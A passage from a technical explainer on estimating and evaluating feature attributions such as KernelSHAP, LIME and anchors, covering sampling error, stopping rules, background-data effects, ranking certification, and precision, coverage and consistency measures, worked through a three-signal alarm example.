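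KernelSHAP fits all the attributions together, so it has no separate observations to average. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) suggests splitting the queries into batches and estimating the attributions from each batch. If the estimates from batches of m queries have a standard deviation of s, the estimate from all n queries has a standard error of about s · √(m/n). With ten batches of 200 queries and s = 0.02, the standard error is about 0.0063. If the sample uses complementary pairs, both members of each pair should go in the same batch.

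Covert and Lee had only experimental evidence that KernelSHAP's error shrinks with the square root of the number of queries. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved it for independently drawn coalitions and derived a formula for the standard errors. In a four-feature example, the formula agreed well with the actual spread of 1,000 repeated estimates, even at 256 samples, the smallest size they tried.

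The batch calculation is less reliable for methods such as RegressionMSR, whose trees fit better as the data grow. For these methods, repeating the whole run several times is safer. Standard errors also don't measure bias. In Covert and Lee's test on a census prediction, nearly all of KernelSHAP's error came from variance, so its standard errors were a good guide to its accuracy. But an uncorrected tree proxy can give similar attributions in every run and still be wrong.

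### When to stop

Covert and Lee's stopping rule compares the largest standard error with the range of the attributions. Sampling stops when

largest standard error < t · (largest attribution − smallest attribution)

with t set to 0.01, for example. The alarm's attributions have a range of 0.5, so the standard errors must fall below 0.005. This takes about 972 orderings, or 35 reversed pairs.

The same quantities can be used to forecast how many queries a run will need. If the largest standard error is currently three times the limit, the run will need about nine times as many queries in total as it has used so far. In Covert and Lee's tests, early forecasts tended to be too high, but later ones were more accurate.

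*shapr* (2025) describes R and Python software that automates this process for conditional attributions. It samples some coalitions, estimates the standard errors by bootstrapping (recomputing the attributions on random resamples of the coalitions), and adds more coalitions if the errors exceed a limit. When it explains many predictions together, it applies this rule to the median prediction, so the errors for up to half of the predictions may still exceed the limit when it stops.

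Ordinary bootstrapping overstates the standard error when the sample includes a large share of all coalitions. Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, points out that the error from sampling coalitions is zero once every coalition has been evaluated. An ordinary bootstrap would still leave some coalitions out of each resample and give a positive standard error. Aanes tests two versions of the bootstrap that account for the share of coalitions already evaluated.

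### Error from the background data

If the background records for the marginal version are a sample from a larger population, each v(S) has an error that sampling more coalitions will not reduce. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) shows that if no coalition's value is wrong by more than ε, the resulting error in any attribution is at most 2ε. Error from sampling coalitions is additional.

Suppose we evaluate all eight of the alarm's coalitions but use 100 randomly drawn inputs as the background. Signal A's attribution varies across reference inputs with a standard deviation of 0.341, so the standard error of its average over the 100 inputs is 0.034. That is 12% of the attribution's exact value, and it comes entirely from sampling the background. This error disappears if the background is the entire group that the analyst wants to compare with, such as all accepted applicants.

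Software can introduce this error without the user noticing. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (2024) cites a report that the SHAP library's exact and tree explainers pick 100 records at random when the background dataset has more than 100. The result may be exact for those 100 records but not for the dataset the user supplied.

An analyst can measure the two errors separately by resampling the coalitions with the background fixed, then redrawing the background with the coalitions fixed. Another option is to draw a new background record for each ordering, so that one standard error covers both errors and each coalition needs one model run instead of 100. For signal A, the estimates from single orderings have a standard deviation of 0.455, so reaching a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,070 orderings.

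Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, measured this effect in a neural network trained on intensive-care records. They drew 100 background samples of each size. Increasing the sample size from 100 to 1,000 records reduced the variance of the attributions by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the feature. When they ranked the features by total importance over 13,476 admissions, the exact order changed even between samples of 1,000 records, especially in the middle of the ranking.

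Rankings for single predictions can be less stable still. Hwang and colleagues explained the same trained models five times, with a new sample of 100 background records each time. For a neural network trained on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, two runs disagreed about the most important feature in 42.9% of comparisons. The budget covered all 1,024 coalitions of the dataset's ten features, so the change in background sample was probably the main cause. On two smaller datasets, the feature that most often ranked first did so about 96% of the time.

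The attributions themselves changed little in these tests. The Euclidean distance between two runs' attributions almost never exceeded a benchmark based on random attributions. A small numerical difference can therefore hide a change in the ranking that matters to the reader.

Repeated runs may agree and still share an error. Hwang and colleagues replaced the background records with cluster averages, which made repeated runs much more alike. But on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features often differed from those computed with the full background. In 78% to 90% of comparisons, the difference exceeded a benchmark based on randomly perturbed rankings.

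### Ties and near-ties

Signals A and B have exactly equal attributions in the alarm, so any sampled ranking between them is noise. Sampling more orderings brings the two estimates closer together, but each signal will still rank higher about half the time. A randomly drawn background also breaks the tie, even when all coalitions are evaluated. With 100 background records, the gap between A and B has a standard deviation of 0.056, about a fifth of either attribution.

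A near-tie has a correct order, but finding it can take many queries. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, estimate the number of observations needed for each of two features, i and j, as

n = (z / (φᵢ − φⱼ))² · (σᵢ² + σⱼ²)

where z is 1.645 for a 10% error rate and the features have separate samples. Ranked by size, A leads C by 0.083, which takes about 19 observations of each. Half the gap would take four times as many, and for A and B the formula divides by zero. Covert and Lee's stopping rule doesn't address this, because it considers the range of all the attributions and not the gap between neighbours.

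Measuring both features on the same coalitions can help. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, show that the order depends on the variance of the difference between two estimates:

σᵢⱼ² = σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2 · covariance

If two features' estimates tend to be too high or too low together, much of the error cancels in the difference between them. One method therefore draws a coalition and measures the effect of adding or removing each feature in turn. The estimator that was most accurate across all the values was not always the best at finding the top-k features.

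### Certifying a set or a ranking

Identifying the top k features is often easier than ranking them. *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for lenders that have to explain refusals. The method computes a confidence interval for each feature, then compares the lowest lower limit inside the current top k with the highest upper limit outside it. Sampling stops when that upper limit exceeds that lower limit by no more than a tolerance ε. Until then, new samples go only to the two features with those limits.

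The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every selected feature has an attribution no more than ε below the true k-th largest. It can therefore stop even when features are nearly tied, but it doesn't guarantee the order of the selected features. The table shows the average number of queries needed to find the top four features with ε = 0.005 and δ = 10⁻⁶, using a single accepted applicant as the baseline.

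| Dataset | Features | Until every interval is narrow | Until the top four are settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 61 | 397,607 | 27,982 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11 | 10,501 | 3,184 |
| HELOC | 23 | 95,641 | 9,221 |
| UCI Credit Approval | 15 | 53,460 | 14,485 |

Goldwasser and Hooker's tests allow no such tolerance. After a run, one test checks whether the top feature is significantly ahead of all the others, then whether the second is ahead of those below it, and so on until a comparison fails. With probability at least 1 − α, all the ranks it verifies are correct. A separate test verifies which features are in the top k, but not their order. Both tests assume independent, normally distributed estimates with known variances. KernelSHAP's estimates are somewhat correlated, but the error rates stayed within α on all five datasets tested.

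The test verified few ranks. On German Credit with α = 0.05, it could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

If an analyst repeats an ordinary test after every batch and stops when it passes, each attempt adds another chance of a false positive. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two alternatives. SPRT-SHAP uses a stricter test that remains valid whenever sampling stops. StableSHAP discards the observations for any two features it fails to separate and draws a new, usually larger, sample for them. SPRT-SHAP verified top-five sets on all five datasets, but it verified the order of those five features on just one dataset, and only with α = 0.2.

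These guarantees hold for a given value function. If that function uses a fixed background sample of 100 records, a certified ranking may still change with a different sample of 100.

When the order of the features remains uncertain, a report can group them into tiers. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) proposes this for uncertainty in the outputs of a tree's leaves, and it works equally well for sampling error. In the alarm example, A and B would share a tier above C.

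### Larger errors at the edge of the data

Conditional attributions have another source of error, because v(S) depends on an estimate of how the features are related. *Precision of Individual Shapley Value Explanations* (Olsen, 2023) examines how this error varies from one input to another. In that paper "precision" means low estimation error, whereas the precision defined earlier is the share of inputs matching an explanation that receive the same prediction.

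Olsen used one of the eight-feature simulations from the earlier comparative study, with 1,000 training records and 250 test inputs. The model was generalised additive, a sum of smooth curves, with terms for two interactions. Olsen compared the true attributions with estimates from all six classes of method, measuring the error for each input as the average absolute difference across the eight features.

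The inputs furthest from the centre of the training data had large errors whichever method Olsen used. Few training records lie near those inputs, so the methods have little evidence about how the features vary together there. Even methods that correctly assumed a normal distribution did worse far from the centre.

Studies usually report one average error over all test inputs, which hides this pattern. If 225 inputs had an error of 0.1 and the other 25 had an error of 0.6, the average would be 0.15, and the method would look accurate even to someone explaining one of the 25 inputs with the larger error.

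Part of the pattern comes from scale. Inputs with predictions far from the average have larger attributions, and their absolute errors tend to be larger too. Relative errors can be worse for predictions close to the average, but dividing the error by the prediction's distance from the average doesn't give a usable measure, because the ratio approaches infinity as that distance approaches zero.

Distance from the centre of the data is easy to compute before explaining an input, but it is a poor guide when the data form several clusters. In the three cases Olsen plotted, most methods still identified the influential features. For an unusual input, the sizes of the attributions are therefore more doubtful than the list of main features.

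## Measuring the precision and generality of an attribution

Even an exact attribution may not help a reader predict what the model will do with the next input. To do that, the reader needs to know which other inputs the explanation applies to and how often the model gives those inputs the same prediction. If-then rules have standard measures of both, but attributions have no agreed equivalent, because a list of numbers doesn't include a condition for when it applies.

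### Precision and coverage of a rule

Ribeiro and colleagues define both measures for anchors. Suppose a rule is true of the input x, and z is another input drawn at random.

- Precision is the probability that f(z) = f(x), given that the rule is true of z.
- Coverage is the probability that the rule is true of z.

These are the values for the alarm with A = 1, B = 1, C = 0:

| Rule | Inputs it applies to | Precision | Coverage |
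|---|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 8 | 0.625 | 1 |
| A is on | 4 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A and B are on | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| A and B are on, C is off | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |

The precisions equal the coalition values v(S) in the first calculation, because v(S) was the share of matching inputs that set off the alarm. For an input that doesn't set off the alarm, the precision is 1 − v(S). Adding a condition never raises coverage, and it doesn't always raise precision. For example, "A is on and C is off" has a precision of 0.5, which is lower than the precision of "A is on" alone.

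The last rule in the table lists every value of the input. Such a rule always has a precision of 1, but it is nearly useless because it applies only to inputs identical to the one explained. Anchors tend to have more conditions, and so apply to fewer inputs, when the prediction is close to the model's decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a census record with a 57% predicted probability of a high salary, for which the anchor had conditions on nine of the twelve features.

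Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, give an example in which a more precise explanation applies to fewer records. They computed two anchors for one record in the Adult census data, where the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The first anchor applied to 7,438 test records, and 95% of them got the same prediction as the record explained. The second had more conditions and applied to only 1,690 records, 98% of which got the same prediction.

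People have to guess which inputs an attribution covers. Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a user who applies every LIME explanation to every test input. Across three datasets and three kinds of model, this user predicted the model's output correctly 66% to 81% of the time. Predictions from anchors, applied only where their conditions held, were correct at least 93% of the time. A second simulated user applied LIME only when its linear model was confident enough, with the threshold tuned on the test data to match the anchors' precision. This user covered more inputs than the anchors in five of the nine cases. Linear explanations can therefore be as general as rules if the user knows which inputs they apply to, but a real user couldn't tune a threshold this way.

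Ribeiro and colleagues also tested 26 students with some training in machine learning. On the census data, students who had seen one LIME explanation felt able to predict the model's output for 89% of new records and got 68% of those right. Students who had seen one anchor made predictions for only 43% but got all of them right. On a dataset about reoffending, both groups were right about 98% of the time, so unclear coverage doesn't always mislead people.

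### Three measures for attributions

Ratul, Serra and Cuzzocrea adapted these ideas to attributions in *Evaluating Attribution Methods in Machine Learning Interpretability* (2021). They reduce each attribution to its top-k features, the k features with the largest values, and ignore the values themselves.

Their first measure is reverse precision:

RPₖ(x) = (opposite-class inputs with the same values as x on x's top-k features) / (all opposite-class inputs)

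Here an input's class is the model's prediction for it. A lower value is better, because an explanation of an alarm shouldn't also fit inputs that don't trigger the alarm.

The alarm is silent for three inputs. For the input A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, A and B tie as the top feature. If we take A as the top feature, the reverse precision is 1/3, because one of the three silent inputs also has A on. If we use the top two features, the reverse precision is 0, because none of the three has both A and B on.

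Reverse precision and precision reverse the order of the condition. Precision starts from the inputs that match and counts how many are in the same class, while reverse precision starts from the opposite class and counts how many match. If p is the share of all inputs in x's class, and m is the share of that class matching x on the top-k features, then

precision = p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)·RPₖ)

For "A is on", p is 5/8, m is 3/5 and the reverse precision is 1/3, which gives the precision of 0.75 in the table above. When a class is rare, precision can be poor even if the reverse precision is very low. Suppose one network record in a thousand is an attack, half of the attacks match an explanation, and the reverse precision is 0.5%. The precision is then only 9%, so ten of every eleven matching records are harmless.

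For generality, Ratul and colleagues count the features that two attributions have in common:

commonₖ(x, y) = |topₖ(x) ∩ topₖ(y)|

They compute this count between x and each of its h nearest neighbours in the same class. The neighbour overlap is the sum, minimum or maximum of the h counts.

In the alarm example, overlap differs from precision. The nearest input that also sounds the alarm is A = B = C = 1, with attributions of 0.083, 0.083 and 0.208. Its top feature is C, while the original input's is A or B, so the two inputs share no top-1 feature. Both explanations can still be perfectly precise, because "C is on" guarantees an alarm and so does "A and B are on". The low overlap correctly reflects the two separate conditions under which the model sounds the alarm.

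The third measure, method agreement, applies the same count to two attributions of one input and averages it over the N inputs of a class:

agreementₖ = (1/N) · Σ |topₖ(x, LIME) ∩ topₖ(x, SHAP)|

Ratul and colleagues call this "consistency", but it is unrelated to the property that Dasgupta and colleagues call by that name, described below.

### Good scores for useless explanations

An explainer that does not use the model can score well on all three measures. The Adult data has a column of census sampling weights. Patel (2026) explains in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that the weight describes how many people a record represents and is not an attribute of the person. The column has so many different values that few records share exactly the same one.

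Suppose an explainer ranks this column as the top feature for every record. Almost no opposite-class record has the same weight, so reverse precision is close to zero. Neighbours always share their top feature, so the overlap is perfect. A second explainer built the same way would also give the same top feature as the first every time.

Reverse precision fails here because it can't distinguish a feature that drives the prediction from one that only has distinctive values. Neighbour overlap fails because it compares the features' names and ignores their values. Ratul and colleagues justify this by assuming that neighbours have similar values, but this assumption doesn't help when the same features are named for every input.

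Perfect scores of this kind also occur in practice. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares explanations across sets of models with similar accuracy. On wine-quality data, LIME named the same top feature for all 27 models across the test inputs. One of the paper's scores is based on cases in which models disagree about the top feature, and LIME got a perfect 1.00 because there were almost no such cases.

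Overlap also rises with k even if the features are chosen at random, since two random sets of k features out of n share k²/n features on average. A more demanding baseline is the overlap between randomly paired inputs of the same class. If neighbours share no more features than these pairs do, the score mostly reflects a fixed list of features for the whole class.

An earlier measure, effective complexity, is less likely to give a misleading result. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) defines the effective complexity of an attribution as the smallest number of top features that must be held fixed to keep the expected error in the prediction below a chosen tolerance while the other features vary. With a tolerance of 10%, the alarm's input A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 has an effective complexity of 2, because fixing A alone leaves a 25% chance of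 a different output. The input A = B = C = 1 has an effective complexity of 1, because fixing C is enough.

An explainer that always ranked the sampling weight first would score badly on this measure, since holding the weight fixed would hardly stabilise the prediction. A low effective complexity also suggests some generality, because many features can vary without changing the prediction. But if the fixed values are rare, the rule still has low coverage, so coverage is worth reporting as well.

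### The attack-detection experiment

Ratul and colleagues applied their three measures to LIME and SHAP on two datasets. The first, UNSW-NB15, contains about 2.5 million records of network traffic, with real normal behaviour and simulated attacks, described by 49 features. The second contains 78,377 records of power-system disturbances, some caused by attacks, described by 128 features.

They trained four kinds of classifier on each dataset. Of the two that did best, random forests and nearest-neighbour models, they chose random forests because SHAP is faster for trees. The forests had accuracies of 95% on network traffic and 92% on the power system. They then averaged the measures over attacks that the forest had correctly detected.

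The original paper only plots the reverse precision. Cuzzocrea, Ratul and colleagues, in *Attribution Methods Assessment for Interpretable Machine Learning*, gave the percentages in 2023:

| Top features (k) | LIME, network | SHAP, network | LIME, power | SHAP, power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 81 | 59 | 52 |
| 2 | 64 | 63 | 32 | 17 |
| 3 | 31.5 | 23 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 | 31 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 27 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
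| 8 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More than 70% of normal network records and more than 50% of normal power-system records shared an attack's value on its top feature. Both papers conclude that attributions lack precision. With k = 1 this is a harsh test, because one feature rarely separates two classes. The researchers also turned each category in the network data into its own yes/no column, so many columns may have only two values, and most normal records could easily share one of those values with an attack.

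Both papers also conclude that neither method is better, which doesn't fit the network results. With six features, SHAP's reverse precision is 0.5%, compared with 27% for LIME, and LIME's is still 14% with ten features. SHAP may have identified features that separate attacks from normal traffic, or it may just have favoured features with many distinct values. The share of attacks that match on the same features would help distinguish these explanations, but neither paper reports it.

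The next table gives the mean neighbour overlap.

| Neighbours (h) | Top features (k) | LIME, network | SHAP, network | LIME, power | SHAP, power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.66 | 4.21 | 0.24 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 10 | 4.47 | 8.50 | 1.16 | 4.78 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.195 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.50 | 4.08 | 0.29 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 10 | 4.23 | 8.29 | 1.17 | 3.67 |
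| 10 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.50 | 4.03 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.23 | 8.19 | 1.20 | 3.17 |

The paper also lists a maximum and a minimum for each case. These differ even when there is only one neighbour, so they can't be the maximum and minimum over neighbours in the formula. They are probably the highest and lowest values across the explained attacks. If so, some network attacks shared all ten top features with their nearest neighbour and others shared only one, whichever method produced the attributions.

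Ratul and colleagues conclude that neither method is general, because even the closest inputs get drastically different attributions. This is a fair description of LIME on the power data, where neighbours shared 0.24 features, compared with an average of 0.20 for two random sets of five features out of 128. It is also partly fair for SHAP on the same data, where neighbours shared fewer than half of their top ten features.

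The conclusion doesn't fit SHAP on network traffic. Neighbouring attacks shared 8.5 of their top ten features on average, compared with about 2 for random sets of ten from the 49 features, and they had the same top feature 78% of the time. But this overlap may be too easy to get. It falls only from 8.50 to 8.19 when the comparison extends from one neighbour to ten. That would happen if SHAP's explanations applied to a wide range of attacks, but also if SHAP ranked nearly the same features highest for every attack. A comparison with random pairs of attacks would help to settle this.

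Sampling noise could also lower the overlap, since an attribution that changes from run to run can't reliably match its neighbours. In Patel's tests on the Adult data, the typical rank correlation between two runs on the same record was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. The top three features usually stayed the same for both methods, so noise would matter more for lower-ranked features. Rerunning each method on the same input would show how much overlap is possible.

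Overlap can also stay perfect while the attributions change considerably. Patel divided ages into three bands of equal width and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of their band. The typical change in SHAP's attribution for age was 59 times as large as the change between reruns, but the top three features were typically the same. Someone who only wants a short list of features would not notice the change, but it matters to someone comparing the size of age's effect with that of occupation.

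### What disagreement between methods means

On both datasets, LIME and SHAP agreed on fewer than half of the top-k features and disagreed most about the top three. The 2023 paper reports the agreement as less than a third. The two methods share only the form of their explanations, so their numbers need not be similar, but Ratul and colleagues found the disagreement surprising because Lundberg and Lee had presented SHAP as unifying LIME and other methods.

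Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between two methods is informative only if both are meant to compute the same quantity. They suggest checking first that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then that both methods use the same value function and baseline. The next step is to measure each method's estimation error against a run with a larger budget. Only disagreement that remains after these checks is substantive. LIME and SHAP fail the second check because they differ in how they fill in missing features and weight the results.

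Even two exact Shapley attributions can disagree. In the earlier example where B copies A and the model is "A or C", the marginal version gives the two largest attributions to A and C, while the conditional version gives them to A and B. Both lists are correct, although they share only A.

Agreement also depends on whether one compares single predictions or averages. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares LIME and SHAP on a credit-risk model using global rankings, which combine the attributions of many predictions. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but ordered those eight quite differently, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.43. LIME's top feature ranked eleventh for SHAP. High overlap in the top ten can therefore hide disagreement about which features matter most.

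### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta and colleagues ask more generally how well the explanation of an input determines the prediction, and they answer with two measures. Let e(x) be the explanation of input x, and let z be another input drawn at random.

- Consistency at x is the probability that f(z) = f(x), given that e(z) = e(x).
- Sufficiency at x is the probability that f(z) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to z, even if z has a different explanation of its own.

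The global versions are averages over all inputs. To see the difference, suppose we explain each of the alarm's eight inputs by the value of the signal with the largest absolute attribution, breaking the tie between A and B in favour of A.

| Explanation | Inputs that receive it | Inputs it applies to | Of these, same output as the input explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A is on" | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| "C is on" | 4 | 4 | 4 |
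| "C is off" | 3 | 4 | 3 |

All inputs that receive the same explanation have the same output, so the consistency is 1. But "A is on" also applies to an input that leaves the alarm silent, and "C is off" also applies to one that triggers it, so each has a sufficiency of 0.75. The average over the eight inputs is 0.875. A reader could recover every output from the explanations alone, but would sometimes be wrong if they treated the explanations as rules.

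An anchor's sufficiency equals its precision, because the anchor applies wherever its conditions hold. An attribution's sufficiency is undefined until someone decides what it means for a list of numbers to apply to another input, so Dasgupta and colleagues measure only consistency for LIME and SHAP.

In theory, SHAP has perfect consistency. Its attributions add up to f(x) minus a constant that is the same for every input, so two inputs with exactly the same attributions have the same output. This requires every attribution to be included and exact, and the explained output must determine the predicted label, as a probability or log-odds does.

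Consistency depends only on the total attribution, so a method that assigned the whole difference to the first feature, regardless of the model, would also be perfectly consistent. Consistency shows whether the explanation contains enough information to recover the prediction, not whether it credits the right features.

LIME doesn't have this guarantee. Dasgupta and colleagues show this with a model with two features that outputs 1 when both have the same sign. The inputs (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) get different outputs, but LIME gives both the same explanation, with 0.44 for the second feature and nothing for the first.

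### Explanations that never repeat

Estimating consistency requires a sample in which explanations repeat. For each of n sampled inputs, let Nᵢ be the number of inputs in the sample that have the same explanation as input i, including i itself. Let Sᵢ be the number of those with the same prediction as i. The estimate is

M = (1/n) · Σ (Sᵢ − 1) / (Nᵢ − 1)

Inputs whose explanation appears only once contribute 0. The same formula estimates sufficiency if Nᵢ and Sᵢ count the inputs to which the explanation applies.

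If we sample each of the alarm's eight inputs once, seven of them score 1 for consistency. The one explained by "A is on" scores 0, because no other input has that explanation. The estimate is 0.875, although the true consistency is 1. (It matches the sufficiency above by coincidence.)

Dasgupta and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the estimate:

mean squared error ≤ 4/n + (Σ p(π) · e^(−(n−1)·q(π)))²

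The sum runs over all explanations π, where p(π) is the share of inputs that receive π and q(π) is the share that count towards Nᵢ. The inputs that count are those that receive π when estimating consistency, and those to which π applies when estimating sufficiency. The first term bounds the variance and shrinks as the sample grows. The second bounds the squared bias, which comes from explanations too rare to appear twice. The bias is always downward.

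A sample of (12/ε) · log(3/ε) inputs for each possible explanation is therefore enough to keep the mean squared error below ε. This bound is very conservative. For a decision tree with 2,048 leaves, each of which is a separate explanation, it gives about 14 million inputs for a typical error of 0.1. In an experiment on the Adult data, about 4,300 inputs were enough to bring the estimate to 0.9, when the true value was 1.

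If explanations never repeat in a sample, an auditor can't use it to estimate consistency, however large it is. Dasgupta and colleagues prove this with two explainers for a model that gives two predictions equally often on an infinite set of inputs. The first explainer gives every input its own explanation, so its consistency is 1. The second groups the inputs into pairs with opposite predictions and gives both members of each pair the same explanation, so its consistency is 0.5. A finite sample almost certainly won't contain both members of any pair, so every explanation in it looks unique and the auditor can't distinguish the two explainers.

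Dasgupta and colleagues also tested an explainer that highlights every word of a film review, which explains nothing. Its true consistency and sufficiency are both 1, because the full text determines the prediction, but both estimates were 0.0. Highlighting the word with the largest weight in the model scored 0.69 for consistency and 0.71 for sufficiency.

### Rounding the attributions

SHAP values usually have many decimal places, so two records almost never get identical attributions. Dasgupta and colleagues tried to give more records the same explanation by simplifying the attributions for boosted-tree models. They kept two decimal places, one decimal place, only the signs, only the order of the features, or only the signs of the five largest attributions.

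| What is kept | Heart | Chess | Avila (manuscripts) | Bank marketing | Adult | Covtype (forest cover) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (unrounded) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Two decimals | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| One decimal | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Signs | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Order | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
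| Signs of top five | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.41 |

On the Adult data, the estimated consistency is 0.02 for unrounded attributions and 0.95 for attributions rounded to one decimal place. SHAP's true consistency is 1, but the unrounded estimate is low because almost no explanations repeat. The uniqueness ratio, which measures how rarely explanations repeat, is 0.98 before rounding and 0.08 afterwards.

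The consistency of 0.95 is for the rounded attributions, which are different explanations from the original ones. Rounding makes attributions easier to check but discards information about their total. The method drops the later digits, which can lower each attribution by almost 0.1. With 14 features, the total can fall by almost 1.4, enough to hide which side of the decision boundary a record is on. The high consistency shows that this rarely caused confusion on the Adult data.

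Scores like these need a baseline. If every record had the same explanation, consistency would be the probability that two random records have the same prediction. About 24% of the Adult test records in Patel's split belong to high earners. If a model predicts high earnings for the same share of records, this probability is 0.24² + 0.76², or about 0.64, well below SHAP's 0.95.

With its coefficients rounded to one decimal place, LIME scored 0.77 and had a uniqueness ratio of 0.00, so nearly all records shared a small number of explanations. This is not much better than giving every record the same explanation. The comparison with SHAP is still not quite fair, because LIME's coefficients are on a different scale and the same rounding can remove more of their information.

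No single way of simplifying the attributions worked best on every dataset. Rounding to one decimal place was best on four of the six, but on the chess data the rounded attributions were still all different and the estimate stayed at zero. Keeping only the signs worked best on the Avila manuscripts, and keeping only the signs of the top five attributions worked best on chess. An analyst who tries several methods and reports only the highest score would overstate the result, so it is better to choose one method in advance and report the uniqueness ratio with its score.

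Using the top-k features is another way to make explanations repeat. *DISCRET* (2024) uses them to compare existing explanation methods with its own, which explains an estimated treatment effect by a rule that selects a group of similar records. Most of the existing methods had extremely low consistency, while the new one scored nearly 100%. The new method's score is largely due to its design, since the same rule always selects the same group and so produces the same prediction.

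The most consistent explanation method can also vary with the population. Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult test data into two groups, one with a larger share of high earners. Anchors had the highest consistency in one group, at 0.934, and rounded SHAP values had the highest in the other, at 0.885. An explanation method that scored well during development may need retesting after the mix of applicants or customers changes.

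### Checking explanations from outside

The same problem limits people who see only a company's decisions and explanations, such as rejected applicants who compare notes. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies explanations that consist of a region around the input and a simple classifier meant to imitate the model within that region. Anchors have this form, and the paper treats LIME and gradient methods as having it implicitly. An auditor receives random inputs with their predictions and explanations, and tries to estimate how often the simple classifiers are wrong.

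The auditor can learn about a region only from other inputs that fall inside it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of inputs needed is roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the coverage of the smallest region. They also give an auditing method that needs about that many inputs, so auditing is practical when the regions are large.

In high dimensions, the region where an explanation is accurate can be extremely small. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, with one class on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer spheres. A linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or has a coverage of at most 3^(1−d), where d is the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions, that is less than one input in a billion.

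Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that outsiders often can't verify explanations without more access to the model. Anchors on tables with few features are an exception, because their regions can be large enough to check. These results don't apply to Shapley attributions, because it is unclear what region or simple classifier they correspond to. The provider has to state which other inputs an attribution is supposed to cover before outsiders can check it this way.

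## Trading generality against precision

For the alarm's input A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, an empty rule has a precision of 0.625 and a coverage of 1. Adding the condition "A is on" raises precision to 0.75 but cuts coverage to 0.5, and then adding "B is on" raises precision to 1 but cuts coverage to 0.25. Adding "C is off" as well would reduce coverage further without improving precision.

The first three rules lie on this input's precision–coverage curve, meaning no other rule does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. "C is off" lies below the curve because it covers as many inputs as "A is on" but has a precision of only 0.25. A reader who needs a guarantee would choose "A and B are on", while one who wants a rough rule for many inputs might settle for "A is on".

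### What a Shapley value averages

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, proved that v(S) is a precision when the model's output is a class label. The output can be coded as 1 for the class the model predicted for x and 0 for any other class. Then v(S) is the average output over inputs with the features in S held at their values in x. This average is the share of those inputs that get the same prediction as x, which is the precision of the rule that fixes S.

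The result holds for any way of filling in the removed features, but the choice determines which precision v(S) measures. In the earlier example, where B copies A and the model is "A or C", the marginal version gives "B is on" a precision of 0.75 because it includes inputs where B is on and A is off, which never occur in real records. The conditional version gives 1 because every real record with B on also has A on, which sets off the alarm.

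The result also doesn't extend to probabilities. If a model gives every input a 60% probability of belonging to a class, v(S) is 0.6 for every coalition, but all inputs get the same label, so every rule has a precision of 1.

When the prediction is a label, each marginal contribution is the precision gained by adding one condition to a rule, and a Shapley value is a weighted average of these gains over all coalitions. In the alarm example, adding signal A when B and C are already known raises precision by 0.5, which, after weighting, accounts for more than half of A's attribution of 0.292. But the resulting rule fixes all three signals, so it applies to only one input. The weights depend only on the number of features in the coalition, not on the rule's coverage.

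A Shapley attribution therefore doesn't select a point on the curve, and its largest entries may not make a good rule. Suppose a second alarm sounds when its power supply D is on and at least one of the signals A and B is on. The power is on 90% of the time, A and B are each on half the time, and all three are independent. The rules compare as follows for the input where D, A and B are all on.

| Features fixed | Precision | Coverage |
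|---|---|---|
| none | 0.675 | 1 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| A and D | 1 | 0.45 |
| A, B and D | 1 | 0.225 |

The Shapley values are 0.117 for A, 0.117 for B and 0.092 for D, so A and B rank highest. But fixing A and D gives higher precision and coverage than fixing A and B. A and B are substitutes, so once a rule includes one, the other adds nothing. Each still contributes to coalitions that leave the other out, which is enough to rank both above D.

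### Anchors: fix the precision, then maximise coverage

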